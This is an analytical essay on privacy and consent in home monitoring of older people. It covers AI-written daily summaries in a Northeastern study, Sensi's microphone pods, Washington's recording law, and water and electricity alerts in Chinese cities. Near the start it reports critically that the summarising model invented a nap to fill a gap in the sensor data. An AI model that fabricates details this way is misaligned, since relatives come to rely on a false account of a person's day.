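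A researcher had approved that day's summary. The check was meant to catch clearly wrong or irrelevant content, and the reported nap looked normal. Only the mother could recognise the error. She wrote to her son that she had been at the doctor's and suggested that the summary should just tell him "mom woke up the a.m. Alive!", which he took as a joke.

The mother does not seem to have minded her son knowing about the appointment. But another resident might have wanted to keep it private, and she could not have corrected the sentence about the nap without mentioning the doctor or making up another reason for being out. She could have deleted it if she had noticed it in time.

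The son could not have spotted the error from the writing. In a test by Choube and colleagues, GLOSS answered 88% of factual questions correctly, while a simpler method answered only 29% correctly. Two people then rated both methods' answers to open-ended questions without knowing which method had produced each answer. GLOSS scored only slightly higher on most criteria, and the raters found the simpler method clearer. The two tests used different questions, but they suggest that people are poor at telling from a fluent answer whether the calculation behind it was right.

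After the model invented a nap, the Northeastern team changed the instructions again. The model still had to mention each of the mother's routine activities, but it had to explain the uncertainty when the sensor data did not support one. This is more honest than inventing a nap, but it may also draw her son's attention to a missed habit. If she skipped her noon walk because of rain, he might read that there was no sign of her usual walk.

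### How mother and son read the same heart rate

The son followed the health section closely and wanted more explanation of unusual figures, so the researchers instructed the model to point them out. On 28 June it flagged a drop in his mother's heart rate to 54 beats a minute at about four in the morning, well below her 30-day average. He gave the sentence a thumbs-up and assumed that she had been asleep, which seems right. The average probably covered whole days, and most people's heart rates are below their whole-day average at that hour.

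She did not like the new emphasis. Her doctor had just told her that her blood pressure was excellent, and she worried that her son would read about brief rises in her heart rate and become alarmed. "I mean, what's he supposed to with the information," she asked. Her son was not alarmed. He had noticed that the model tended to make a figure sound worrying and then explain that it was normal, and he had got used to this. A relative reading such a text for the first time would not know to expect it.

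The mother and son had not spoken on the phone for about two weeks, so she had no easy way to find out how he felt. The researchers added a way for him to reply to her messages on the website, but he never used it. About halfway through the three months, she still did not know what he got out of the summaries.

She was willing to share the figures because he was interested in them, but she worried about how he would interpret them. Encryption and local processing would not address that concern. Other families may object to the disclosure itself. One adult participant in *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, a study of only children, imagined a parent protesting, "You are my child, not my doctor."

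### What she could remove and what he could not know

Each summary was ready an hour before it was due to go to the son, normally at nine. During that hour the mother could click any sentence to remove it, or hold back the whole summary. If she did nothing, the system sent it. Both had agreed to this default, which spared her a daily chore. But on the four days when she did not open the website, her son got a summary she had not seen. Some of the emails announcing a new summary had gone to her spam folder.

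The mother removed ten sentences over three days. On 11 July, for example, she removed one about a spike in her heart rate. She edited more when she had more time, and when the model called her day of fever restful, she left the sentence in and asked, "why would I bother." The small number of deletions may therefore not mean that she was happy with the rest, although she did tell the researchers that there was nothing she absolutely refused to share.

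The mother's control over the summary had other limits. As the researchers describe it, she could remove sentences the model had written, but the page also showed figures such as her heart rate range. Removing the sentence about a spike would not have helped much if the highest value was still there. The son could also see her step count since midnight before the summary was ready. To decide what he should read about her heart, she first had to read it herself, although she did not want to be "that aware" of what her heart was doing.

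Deletion hid a sentence only from the son. The researchers kept the one about the spike, and it now appears in their paper.

The son could not tell whether his mother had removed anything from the summaries. At the first check-in he complained that they were repetitive, then realised that she might be taking things out, and said he would not mind. Hiding removals protects the resident. If the page had shown "one sentence removed", he might have asked what it was, and she would have had to explain herself.

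Because a resident can delete sentences from the summary, her son cannot rely on it to be complete. If she removed the only sentence about a fall, he would read about an ordinary day. He is more likely to notice if she withholds the whole summary, because nothing would arrive at the usual time of nine. Relatives should know from the start that deletion is possible, so that they don't treat a reassuring summary as proof that all is well.

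### Fairer summaries or shorter ones

The researchers propose that designers of future systems check whether some rooms or activities have many more sensors than others, and how many readings a typical event produces. They say a model should use words such as "active" relative to the resident's own habits. Residents should be able to choose which activities matter to them and how they want to come across, and to comment on every summary. The researchers also advise against measuring success by how often a family talks. This mother and son kept calling and emailing as they had before, though she came to expect him to glance at the summary every day.

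These are sensible ways to make a summary fairer, but several require more data about the resident, and none limits how much a summary may cover or how long a relative may keep it. At the start, both mother and son mainly wanted him to know that she was up and well, which one line each morning would have told him. Within a few weeks he was reading about her heart rate, her outings and her classes, largely because he found them interesting. After her joke about waking up alive, the researchers shortened the period the summary covered but kept its sections, and she did not ask for a bigger change.

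Another option is to send nothing on ordinary days. A participant in *Development and User-Centered Evaluation of Smart Systems for Loneliness Monitoring* would want others to know about a breakdown after three weeks without company, but not about "feeling a bit off". The summary would then become an alert, and somebody would have to set the threshold for sending it.

### What thirty harmless summaries reveal together

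Imagine a woman called Ruth, whose son gets one line a day, such as "Up at 7:10, out from 10:00 to 12:00, cooked supper, home overnight." She would happily tell a neighbour any of this, but her son keeps the lines and counts them up after a month. The son in the study could also look back through earlier days on the website.

| In Ruth's summaries | Days 1–10 | Days 11–20 | Days 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
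| Average time she got up | 07:05 | 07:30 | 08:20 |
| Days she went out | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Days she cooked supper | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Nights away from home | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The son now has evidence that his mother is slowing down. The dates also show that she is out every Tuesday and Friday from ten until noon, so anyone who obtained the texts would know when the flat was empty. All three nights away were Saturdays, which suggests she was seeing someone and has stopped. No single line of the thirty contains any of these facts. He could also be wrong, because a long cold followed by a sprained ankle might produce the same table.

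Instead of counting, he could paste the thirty lines into a chatbot and ask whether his mother was declining. Researchers deliberately look for similar patterns, as SERENADE's software does in its daily figures. The cohort study in *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline* is meant to detect early decline from home sensors that record no sound or video.

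The real son had begun doing something similar by hand. After two weeks he thought his mother's heart rate was higher later in the week, and he planned to watch it. At the next check-in he thought it was "slightly ticking up", though not enough to worry him. Together, the summaries had given him a small medical history that she had never decided to share as a whole.

A summary can therefore intrude on a resident even if no raw data leave her home. In the Northeastern study the intrusion was mild. The mother felt misrepresented and sometimes anxious, but she wanted the summaries to continue when the study ended. Ruth's case could be much worse, depending on what her son did with the table. Deleting each summary after a day or two would make the counting harder, although he could still take screenshots. Leaving out the outings and nights away would work better, because he would have no record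 of them to count.

### One family and some larger studies

A study of one mother and son cannot show how common these problems are. The researchers chose a healthy woman and a relaxed son partly because tension seemed unlikely, and they argue that the same problems could be more serious where a resident has dementia or a family is in conflict. That is plausible, but such families might also gain more from the summaries. The pair also had unusual support. For most of the study, researchers read the summaries before they were sent, and they kept adjusting the system to suit the pair. In the last 23 days, when contact with the researchers was more casual, the son opened 78% of the summaries.

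Larger studies have examined sharing with family, but they did not follow families who received AI-written summaries. In a questionnaire between 2018 and 2022, people told Schoenfeld and colleagues that they would share sensor data with family. The two older women in the Northeastern interviews were just as relaxed about samples, and so was the mother before the summaries started going to her son.

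Li, Zong and colleagues (*Privacy vs. Awareness*, 2023) held two focus groups and ten interviews with older people and adult children. They concluded that systems should not explicitly show adult children any private activity, or any video. Their own design shows a parent's movements on a floor plan, so a son could still notice a long stay in the bathroom. Li, Katsuragawa and Wallace (*A Glimpse, Not a Gaze*, 2026) plan to have parents and their adult children judge AI-drawn sketches of their days for ten days, but have not yet reported results.

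Sensors can also help someone stay at home. In *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, a carer said the sensors let her father live alone with worsening dementia after he had refused all home care. The same evaluation found that activity data sometimes gave people new worries about risk.

*Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology* (Berridge and Wetle, 2019) provides the clearest evidence of disagreement within families. Berridge and Wetle interviewed 18 older women who received meals at home, and separately interviewed adult children of ten of them. None was using the technology, so the answers were about imagined situations. Three of the ten mothers were open to activity sensors, compared with six of the ten children. Whenever a mother and her child disagreed about a device, the child wanted it. One mother objected to her children knowing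 how often she went to the bathroom and when she had visitors, and most of the mothers had some concern about keeping romantic relationships private.

All ten children thought their mothers would not understand how the devices worked, yet every mother explained them correctly. Seven of the children did not think it was important for their mothers to fully understand. Nine were confident they could persuade their mothers to accept monitoring, and one said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted."

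## Sensi: a microphone in an 86-year-old's home

The families Berridge and Wetle interviewed were only imagining the devices. In a June 2026 WIRED article, *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching*, the journalist Steven Blum described a real one in his 86-year-old father's home in Seattle. It is called Sensi, a system of small microphones that care agencies install for their clients.

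Blum lives 5,000 miles from his father. An excerpt in Longreads (2026) describes how the family began to worry in 2024 that his father would fall. Blum first took his father's side, because the house is almost a shrine to his mother, who died in 2019, and because he remembered the grim institution where she had once spent a month. When he told a friend that his father should live as he liked, she replied that she would like "the right to fall down" in old age.

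His father resisted the microphones, then agreed after his children pressed him. Sensi marked him as a possible fall risk, monitored his speech for words related to falls, and sent a private exchange to his caregivers. The microphones also picked up a guest's words. He still called the system "pretty weird" but "worth it", according to The Hustle's *How age tech is keeping grandma out of a nursing home*.

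### From the pods to the agency

The microphones are in three pods, each about the size of a deck of cards, which plug into wall sockets. Griswold (2025), a home care company, tells customers that they need no internet connection because the pods "only collect audio data". Sensi supplies a router with the pods, so the audio leaves the house through Sensi's connection instead of the customer's. A customer could easily conclude from Griswold's explanation that the audio stays in the house.

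According to Home Instead's *Meet Sensi, Your Virtual Care Companion*, the pods send "care-related audio" to Sensi's cloud, where software filters it, analyses it and turns it into data points. The agency sees alerts and trends on a dashboard. In CNIL's terms, the data go from IN to OUT. The pods seem to select some of the audio themselves, since Griswold describes certain sounds as triggering them. But they probably also send sound that isn't relevant to care, since the cloud software still has to filter what it receives. Neither company says how much sound leaves the home.

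Sensi's statements about what it does with conversations conflict. In *Home Care Has Been Flying Blind for Decades* (2026), its chief executive, Romi Gubes, wrote that "no personal conversation content is processed or stored". A month later, in Globes' *8 Sensi.AI*, she listed the sounds that reveal a person's condition, from groans to laughter, and added "everything that is said". Sensi.AI's *Terms and Conditions* (2026) include a template notice warning care workers that the devices may record nearby conversations "regardless of the conversation's nature".

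The father's experience fits the second and third accounts. Software can't pick out a word about falling without processing the speech around it. Blum also requested transcripts, which could exist only if the system had turned speech into text. Gubes may mean that the software discards conversation it classifies as irrelevant to care. It would still keep some of the most personal conversations, such as a man telling a friend that he nearly fell in the shower.

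ISRAEL21c's *An AI monitor that aims to take care of our elderly relatives* reports Gubes as saying that nobody has access to the raw audio and that the system produces short clips. An agency owner quoted in *Sensi Reviews* likewise assures clients that he can't "go in and listen". This rules out a live feed for the agency, but a short clip is still raw sensor data, and the clip that matters most to the agency may be the one the resident least wants anyone to hear.

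Nurses, social workers and therapists have also listened to recordings, according to Gubes. They analysed thousands of hours of sound to train the model, from a dataset of more than 1,000 years of audio. If that figure refers to stored recordings, it is about 8.8 million hours, or a week of continuous sound from each of 50,000 homes. It may instead refer to the total time that pods have been running. Some of the early data came from a chain of retirement homes in Israel.

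The terms set no date for deleting home recordings. Sensi's *Business Associate Addendum* (2023) requires the company to return or destroy health information, if feasible, when its contract with an agency ends. The addendum applies only to agencies that count as "covered entities" under HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law. An agency that provides only privately paid, non-medical help may not be one. The addendum lets an agency audit Sensi only with Sensi's consent. It gives no rights to third parties, so the father could not enforce it.

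Sensi gives conflicting advice on where to put the pods. Its page for families, *Sensi for Seniors*, assigns one pod each to the bathroom, bedroom and living room. The model wording for users in the *Terms and Conditions* makes them responsible for not installing the system where people may expect privacy, such as bedrooms and restrooms. A resident who follows the family page therefore puts two of the three pods in rooms that the model wording rules out.

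### What the agency gains

A microphone might help agencies learn what happens in a client's home. A care worker may be there for a few hours a day, and nobody from the agency sees what happens during or after the visit. One owner in *Sensi Reviews* says most clients refuse cameras and nearly all refuse another worker, but they will accept Sensi. Some cameras now detect falls automatically, but Sensi's software also detects coughing, a cry of pain or a change in bathroom visits. Gubes adds that wearable alarms work only if the person remembers to wear them.

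Agencies also gain financially. One reports that it has gone from 2,900 to more than 4,000 hours of care a week since it started using Sensi. Part of the appeal, Gubes told Globes, is that families will be willing to buy more care if the data show that someone is in distress for many hours a day. Sometimes they should buy more, but the agency that interprets the alerts also sells the care. A resident who is labelled a fall risk can't easily tell whether he needs a helper in the afternoons or the agency just wants to sell him more hours.

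Evidence that Sensi improves health is thin. Gubes reports that a pilot reduced hospitalisation to 18% in its first year, from a 54% baseline in PACE, an American public programme for frail older people. She cites no study, and the pilot's clients may have been healthier than the average PACE member or received more care. One agency reports that its readmission rate fell from 4.74% in 2024 to 4.35% in part of 2025, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gubes also mentions clients who had repeated emergency visits and then went months without one. But people tend to get a device after a bad spell, and many would have had fewer emergencies afterwards even without it.

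The company's 90% accuracy figure is hard to interpret. Suppose the software assesses 200 sounds a day in one home and only one needs attention. If it classified 90% of them correctly, it would raise about 20 false alarms a day. Few agencies would tolerate that, so the figure presumably measures something else, but Gubes does not explain what.

The National Council on Aging's *A New Era of Care* (2026), which describes Sensi among many other products, found very few rigorous, independent evaluations of AI tools for home care. Sensi's marketing, in *Sensi for Seniors*, promises that the system would detect a fall or a call for help, and quotes a relative who believes it saved her mother's life. But in its contract, the *Terms and Conditions*, Sensi warns agencies that the product is not an emergency response system and that they should not rely on its insights for any clinical or non-clinical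 decision.

The system may still help Blum's father, because a care worker who hears that he had a bad night may check on him earlier than planned. But he is giving up the privacy of his conversations for a benefit that nobody has measured independently.

### Agreeing under pressure

The father could legally have refused the pods and gone on living in his house without them. But his children would have kept worrying, and he would have had to keep arguing with people he loves. If he then fell, they could have told him that he had been warned.

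The possibility of a nursing home was behind this. Blum had found studies linking a move to a nursing home with faster cognitive decline, but people often move because they are already declining, so cause and effect are hard to separate. *Sensi for Seniors* reports that without Sensi its users "would have to leave the homes they love". A father can hear that sentence as an ultimatum even when his son repeats it out of honest concern.

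For someone already managing at home, the realistic alternatives also include an alarm button, a motion sensor, more visits or accepting more risk. Leaving these out makes the microphone seem much more necessary than it is. He may also have no financial reason to refuse, since Griswold offers Sensi free to its existing clients.

Care agencies know that many parents resist monitoring. Comfort Keepers' *No Cameras, No Compromises*, a page from the company's Memphis branch, advises families on "framing it around what it offers rather than what it monitors". This probably helps get a parent's agreement, but it is a poor way to get informed consent, because parents most need to know what the system monitors. The branch does promise to respect the wishes of a client who wants no monitoring.

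Longreads asks whether an 86-year-old can truly grasp what he is agreeing to. The difficulty seems to come from Sensi's inconsistent statements about conversation, not from age. The mothers in Berridge and Wetle's study understood the devices better than their children expected, and Blum's father may well have understood that microphones would pick up sounds in his house. To give informed consent, he also needed to know that a remark about falling could reach his caregivers. His children could hardly have told him that with confidence from Sensi's statements, and a younger person reading the same pages would have the same difficulty.

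He can stop the recording. Sensi's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells families that they can turn the system off at any time, then adds that "there is no need to". Because the pods plug into the wall, he could also unplug the one in the living room before a friend came round. But he would have to remember each time and would lose fall detection in that room. He might also have to explain to his children or the agency why the pod was off. A button that paused the pods for two hours without notifying anyone, then restarted them, would suit him better.

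His later opinion that the system was worth it deserves some weight. People often come to accept things their families have pushed on them, sometimes because the family was right. His opinion would deserve more weight if someone other than his children or the agency had asked him for it, after showing him the clips and transcripts from his first month. A trial period that ended automatically would also help, because he would have to choose to continue instead of having to object.

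### Berridge's case for control, and the care-home alternative

Clara Berridge, a professor of social work at the University of Washington, argues that monitoring technology has values built into it, such as the idea that safety justifies an invasion of privacy (*Older adults want more say in companion robots, AI and data collection*, University of Washington, 2023). An older person may not share that priority. She also points out that monitored older people, unlike younger adults, can't depart from their routine without triggering an intervention. In her research on long-term care, she found that older people had little meaningful say over what data others collected about them, and that it was a mistake to believe most didn't want one.

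Families often avoid the discussion. Berridge (2024) reports that caregivers are reluctant to involve people with dementia when they expect to disagree with them, and quotes one who said, "I would love it and my mom would hate it." Companies often aim remote monitoring at people with memory problems. But when Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (*Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, 2022) surveyed 825 Americans about options for controlling such devices, nobody knew how the preferences of people with memory problems compared with other people's.

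Monitoring can also change what people do. According to Berridge (2021), common risks include people behaving as the watcher expects and insurers using the data to raise premiums or deny cover. KFF Health News' *When the Eye on Older Patients Is a Camera* also reports people changing their habits in response to the technology. With a microphone, the obvious change is to stop saying certain things. If Blum's father learns that talking about falls leads to a call from the agency, he may stop mentioning them to friends. He would then miss a chance to get advice or sympathy, and Sensi would no longer collect the information it was monitoring for.

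Supporters of monitoring reply that refusing it can also do harm, because some older people will lose their homes as a result. Congdon (2026) reports in *Can Intelligent Monitoring Help Older Adults Live Safely at Home Longer?* that Canada's waiting list for long-term care has more than tripled in ten years in British Columbia and exceeds 50,000 people in Ontario. Many of these people are at home with only a few hours of help a week. Without a sensor, someone who falls may lie on the floor until somebody visits. A care home also takes away far more privacy than three microphones do, since staff come into the bedroom and help with washing.

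This is a strong argument for offering monitoring, especially to someone who would choose it over moving, but it doesn't justify any particular amount of recording. The Canadian system that Congdon describes is being tested with bathroom sensors that count toilet flushes. Software combines the count with body temperature from a mattress pad to estimate the risk of a urinary infection, and the company sends a nurse to test for one. The system has optical sensors elsewhere in the home and its own privacy problems, but it can look for an infection without recording what anyone says in the bathroom.

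Congdon also reports that one family was keen on the system but held back because the mother had dementia and couldn't consent. They may have denied her something useful, but they at least treated her inability to consent as a reason to stop. Blum's father, by contrast, was able to object, and his children kept pressing him.

### The guest and Washington's recording law

The guest in Seattle had no part in the family's discussions. Washington is one of the American states that require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 9.73.030 Intercepting, recording, or divulging private communication* applies this rule to individuals and companies, however the recording device "is powered or actuated", so a microphone that starts only when it detects a keyword is not exempt. WashingtonLawHelp's legal-aid guide *Recording someone*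 explains that breaking the rule is a crime.

This law does not protect the father's coughs and toilet flushes, because they are not conversations, but his talk with a guest in his living room almost certainly is a private conversation, and the guest must consent too. In the model wording in Sensi's *Terms and Conditions*, the user consents "for yourself and any other person entering your premises", but a host can't give a guest's consent under a statute that requires it from everyone in the conversation. Under the same wording, users must also notify people who come in and record nobody without permission, which is closer to what the law requires.

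The statute treats consent as obtained if one person in the conversation announces to the others, in any reasonably effective way, that it is about to be recorded or transmitted. If the conversation is recorded, the announcement must be on the recording too. To comply this way, Blum's father would have to say something like "There are microphones in here that may record us" each time a friend sat down. Software that saves only care-related clips might then discard the announcement and keep a later remark about his balance. A sign by the door would inform visitors, but it would not put an announcement on the recording. Guests might still be held to have consented if they read the sign and kept talking, but not if they knew nothing about the microphones.

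As an exception, one person's consent is enough for conversations of an emergency nature, such as reporting a medical emergency. This would probably cover the father calling to a neighbour from the bathroom floor, but it would not cover two friends discussing a fall last winter. A keyword detector may fail to distinguish the two.

A lawsuit in Seattle over Amazon's Alexa speakers shows how hard it is for a bystander to use this law. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed* (2022) reports that in 2022 the judge dismissed the wiretap claims of people who had registered their own devices, finding that they had consented. People living with a device registered by someone else had a stronger case. But in July 2025 the judge refused to let them claim wiretap damages as a group because they had offered no way to count each person's unauthorised recordings,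 according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025). Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* reports that by April 2026 only some of them still had individual wiretap claims.

Those people lived with the speakers, but a guest who spends an afternoon in a house with Sensi pods may never learn that the pods recorded anything. The evidence is on a dashboard that belongs to the agency.

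Washington protects residents much better in adult family homes, which the state licenses to care for a few people in an ordinary house. According to Washington DSHS's *Adult Family Home (AFH) Information Sheet Electronic Monitoring* (2021), such a home may use audio monitoring only if the resident has requested it, and only in that resident's bedroom. Any roommate must consent in writing. The home must review the arrangement with the resident at least every quarter and stop monitoring when the resident no longer wants it. A guardian or someone with power of attorney needs a specific court order to consent to audio on the resident's behalf.

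If Blum's father moved into one of these homes, his children's wishes would not be enough to put a microphone in his room, and someone would ask him four times a year whether he still wanted it, a review he does not get in his own house.

### Care workers as subjects of the recording

Gubes had the idea for Sensi after discovering abuse at her daughter's nursery, so checking on carers was part of its purpose from the start. When Sensi joined HCAOA, a trade association for home care agencies, its message to fellow members promoted the product to owners "whose hardest task is managing employees from afar". Sensi's *Frequently Asked Questions* state that the system reports exceptional moments of care and signs of risk during shifts. An agency could use these reports to grade workers' performance, although the same document states that the system is not there for that purpose.

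Recordings can reveal rough treatment that a resident with dementia may be unable to report, and they can clear a worker whom a family has wrongly accused. One agency owner also values hearing about excellent care that nobody would otherwise have noticed. But the National Council on Aging warns that workers may resent a culture of surveillance in which a system could report any slight mistake. A short clip can also mislead a supervisor, who may hear anger when a worker raises her voice because the resident is hard of hearing.

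Workers also consent under pressure, because a worker who refuses to sign the notice may lose the shift. *Terms and Conditions* makes the agency responsible for getting any consent required from its staff. In Washington, a worker who signs has probably satisfied the recording law for her own conversations with the client. The notice does not cover her child if she takes the child's call on speakerphone.

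Agencies have the opposite concern when a family installs the equipment. In *Patient Surveillance Systems in the Home* (2025), a discussion on a trade association's forum, an anonymous member asked how others protect employees' privacy when clients have active cameras and microphones, especially in states that require everyone's consent to recording. With Sensi, the agency provides the microphone, so the worker can't expect the agency to oppose it on her behalf.

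### Alerts without words

A different design would analyse the sound inside each pod, delete it within seconds and send only a fixed alert containing nobody's words. The technology exists in some form. Sensory's *AI That Listens, Sees, and Understands* advertises speech and sound recognition that runs wholly on the device, but this is a vendor's claim and does not show that a cheap pod could match Sensi's cloud software. The design needs the fixed alert as well as local analysis, because a pod that analysed speech locally and then sent a quotation would still have exposed Blum's father.

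| Sound in the home | Possible word-free alert | What the recipient would still learn |
|---|---|---|
| A thump and a groan | "Possible fall in the bathroom" | Where he is and that he may be hurt |
| Forty coughs in a night | "Coughing more than usual" | That he may be ill |
| Repeated flushing after midnight | "More bathroom visits than usual" | That he may have an infection |
| Telling a guest he nearly fell | None | Nothing |
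| Confusion about which pills to take | None, or "Sounds distressed" | Too little to prevent a medication error |

This design would have kept the father's private exchange from his caregivers and the guest's words from everyone outside the house. Sensi would have no transcripts to store or leak, and no home recordings for staff to annotate. It would also be in a better legal position, because Washington's statute concerns devices designed to record or transmit a conversation, and Sensi would have a good case that a pod that could do neither falls outside it. A court might still have to decide whether holding sound in memory for a few seconds counts as recording.

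He would lose some protection. The last row of the table matters because Sensi claims to detect medication errors, and speech is often the only sign of one. As with Apple's written descriptions, nobody could check an alert against a recording. A supervisor who received "Raised voices, 10:14" could not find out whether the worker had been shouting in anger or speaking loudly to help a deaf client.

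Several harms would remain. The agency would still know about his nights, his cough and his visits to the bathroom, and could use them to sell his family more hours. It could label him a fall risk because of a few thumps. Visitors would still affect the alerts, and a care worker would still work beside a sensor her employer had installed. He would also have to trust that the pods discarded the audio, which his family couldn't verify by looking at them.

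Local analysis would not have made his consent freer either. It might have increased the pressure on him to agree, because his children could have truthfully told him that nobody would hear him. He would have lost his most persuasive objection, and might have found it harder to explain that he simply didn't want to be monitored.

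## Guangzhou and Hefei: alerts from water, power and door data

In Guangzhou, in southern China, the civil affairs bureau, which runs services for older people, uses household water and electricity records to notice when someone who lives alone may be in trouble. A water meter is harder to notice or disconnect than Sensi's pods, which Blum's father could see in his wall sockets and unplug. Hefei, in eastern China, uses sensors on front doors for a similar purpose. Public officials are among those who receive the alerts in both cities.

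Spain and Hong Kong have tried this too. Andalusia, in Spain, already phoned older people regularly, but someone could have a fall between calls, so the region, the city of Malaga and the local water company began to check water use remotely, according to European Social Network's *enhancing telecare intelligent water meters*. In Hong Kong, the power company CLP analyses smart-meter readings so that welfare groups can offer help. RTHK's *CLP switches to high gear in checks on lone elderlies* (2025) links that programme to public concern about people living alone who needed help and died before anyone found them.

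### From a dripping tap to a phone call

林 and 乐 (2026), two journalists at the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describe the Guangzhou scheme in *老有所依｜毫米波雷达走进卧室，AI打开养老新世界*. The water and electricity suppliers connect their systems to the city's elderly-care platform, Suiyiyang. Each household has its own model, trained on its past water and electricity use, which checks for long periods without any use and for sudden surges.

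In the one case they describe, a 76-year-old who lived alone had very regular habits. One day in 2026 the meter recorded two hours of continuous water use, and the platform raised an alert. A staff member phoned, learned that the resident was staying with relatives, and told the family about the alert and a possible leak. The relatives went to the flat, found the bathroom tap dripping and turned it off.

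No official entered the flat, and the resident avoided a flood or a bill for wasted water. But staff learned from the phone call that the flat was empty and where the resident was staying. Unless the meter itself detects continuous flow, the system also needs much more frequent readings than billing does to recognise two hours of it. Sydney Water's *Smart meters* explains that the company's new meters send a reading every hour instead of every three months, and that hourly readings can reveal a tap running all night.

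Hefei uses a simpler rule, issuing an alert if the front door has not opened for 24 hours and a more urgent one after 48 hours. Unusual electricity use can also trigger an alert. CCTV News (2026) reports in *智能门锁、用水检测预警 科技助力守护老人居家安全* that the city monitors more than 13,100 people and sends alerts to their children and to community workers, the local staff who check on residents.

In Hefei's Luyang district, more than 600 homes have devices such as door sensors and smoke detectors, according to Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026). Most of the residents are 80 or older. The devices produce about a dozen alerts a day, or roughly one per home every seven weeks. Relatives, community workers and community officials share the job of responding.

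On 15 June 2026, Luyang staff received an alert that one resident's door had not opened for more than 48 hours. They phoned several times, got no answer and went to the home at once. They did not learn that the resident was in hospital with lung trouble until they reached the family. CCTV News published the resident's name and illness.

### Why so many alerts come from empty homes

In both cases the resident was somewhere else and already had company or care. Such cases are likely to be common, because a door sensor registers that a door opened but not who went through or in which direction, and meters have a similar limitation.

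| Situation | Door | Water | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well, but staying in | No openings | Normal | Normal |
| Staying with relatives | No openings | None | Fridge and standby only |
| Collapsed on the bedroom floor | No openings | None | Fridge and standby, perhaps a lamp |
| Away, with a tap dripping | No openings | Continuous | Fridge and standby only |
| Collapsed, with a tap running | No openings | Continuous | Fridge and standby, perhaps a lamp |

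Water data can distinguish a quiet day indoors from an emergency, which door data can't, but neither can reliably distinguish an emergency from a holiday. Shanghai's Putuo district raises an alert when a home uses less than ten litres of water in a day, which is perhaps two toilet flushes. CCTV News reports 953 such alerts in a month, mainly because people were travelling, staying with their children or in hospital.

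A fixed limit can also miss emergencies. A tap that leaks ten millilitres a minute loses more than 14 litres a day, enough to keep a home's water use above Putuo's limit while its resident lies on the floor. Guangzhou's household models should handle this better because they also look for unusual flow.

Door and meter alerts are also slow. If a resident comes home at ten on Tuesday morning and falls at eleven, Hefei's door rule doesn't trigger an alert until ten on Wednesday. Chen Xu, a sociologist at Wuhan University, told 林 and 乐 that such monitoring may bring help too late after a heart attack or stroke. Radar is much faster. In one Nanjing community, where 87 homes have it, a resident fell in the bathroom and a social worker arrived within minutes of the alert. That speed requires a sensor that tracks the resident's movements inside the home, in this case in the bathroom.

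People can do some of this checking without meters. *广州 聚力筑基兴产业 破壁通联提质效* (New Express, 2026) describes a Guangzhou care centre whose workers deliver meals and then check whether residents have taken them in. These checks have led workers to people who had fallen. A national notice described in *敲门问平安 服务暖人心* (Legal Daily, 2026) requires a visit, phone call or video call at least once every two weeks to the older people at highest risk. A fortnightly visit will seldom find a fall in time, but a visitor can notice that someone is lonely or has stopped cooking.

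Zhao Fei, the official responsible for ageing policy in Luyang, told Xinhua that staff could hardly find such risks through inspections alone. That is plausible for 600 homes, but the figures don't show how many of the dozen daily alerts were emergencies. The figures come from the officials who run the schemes, and Xinhua and CCTV are state media. 林 and 乐 consulted outside academics, who commented on this type of monitoring in general and not on Guangzhou's results. An independent evaluator would need the outcome of every alert and a count of the emergencies that triggered no alert.

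### What the model learns from each check

Guangzhou's bureau acknowledges that family visits, short hospital stays and holidays cause false alarms. The false alarms take up the time of grid workers, who each look after a small area for the local government. The bureau sends the result of every check back to the water and electricity suppliers to help them train their algorithms and reduce false alarms.

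Suppose a woman spends most weekends with her daughter. The first few Saturdays without water use each lead to a phone call, and each time the grid worker records that she was away. The model then learns that it is normal for this household to use no water from Friday evening to Sunday evening. She gets fewer unnecessary calls, but if she collapses at home one Friday night, the model may treat the lack of water use as another weekend away and not send an alert until Monday.

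More training won't necessarily solve this problem. Emergencies are rare, so nearly all the checks will find a false alarm, and a model trained only to avoid false alarms will do best by never raising an alarm at all. It also won't be corrected when it misses an emergency, unless somebody reports the case to the scheme. The bureau should therefore judge the models by missed emergencies too, even though these are much harder to count than wasted visits. An unnecessary phone call every few weeks is much less of a nuisance than a false alarm every hour or two, the rate of the simple local detectors in Senecta's tests.

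The feedback also gives the water company new information about the resident. Before the check, the company knew only that a customer had stopped using water. If the result reads "in hospital", it also learns the reason. 林 and 乐 do not report how much detail the bureau sends, but "false alarm, resident away" would be enough for training.

### Coarse readings in other people's hands

A water meter measures the whole home, so it can't show which room the resident is in, and it records no pictures or speech. A day of readings reveals far less than a day of Sensi's audio. But the readings leave the home, which makes the system IN → OUT in CNIL's terms, and the resident has no control over the copies.

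The most sensitive thing these readings reveal is when a resident is away. A day with no water use and only a fridge running suggests an empty flat, and the platform links that flat to an older person who lives alone. A burglar could use a current list of such homes. Over several months, the readings would also show a resident's nights away, much as Ruth's summaries did for her son.

Utilities with smart meters often hold detailed readings anyway. 新民晚报 (2024), a Shanghai evening newspaper, reports that a water company rang a woman living alone because her meter was running too fast. She was out at the time. She was an ordinary customer with an unexplained bill, yet the company had her water use for each day, including a jump from 1.14 tonnes to 10.58 tonnes on 3 October, when she was travelling.

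Guangzhou's scheme also links such readings to a person's care records. New Express reports that the city has gathered more than 34 million records about older people, in 92 categories, though it does not specify whether these include water and electricity readings. The Suiyiyang platform also hosts AI agents from outside developers, including one built with the technology company Ant that interprets medical reports, according to Yangcheng Evening News's *手机下单、养老服务送到家，广州养老“指尖时代”近了* (2026). The article does not suggest that the agents can read utility data, but residents would still need to know who can, and for what purpose, to make an informed choice.

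### "No privacy pressure"

The bureau told 林 and 乐 that the scheme doesn't disturb residents, puts no privacy pressure on them and gives them nothing to operate. It also said that some residents worry about data collection. The two statements are compatible if "privacy pressure" means feeling watched, which a meter is unlikely to cause. The bureau's description is therefore fair as a comparison with cameras. But a resident who doesn't feel watched can still object to officials knowing that she spent the night elsewhere, and the description doesn't answer that objection.

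The bureau says taking part is voluntary, but refusing presumably stops only the link to the care platform, because the utility still needs to measure what the resident uses. 林 and 乐 do not report how many people have refused, how someone leaves the scheme or what happens to earlier readings.

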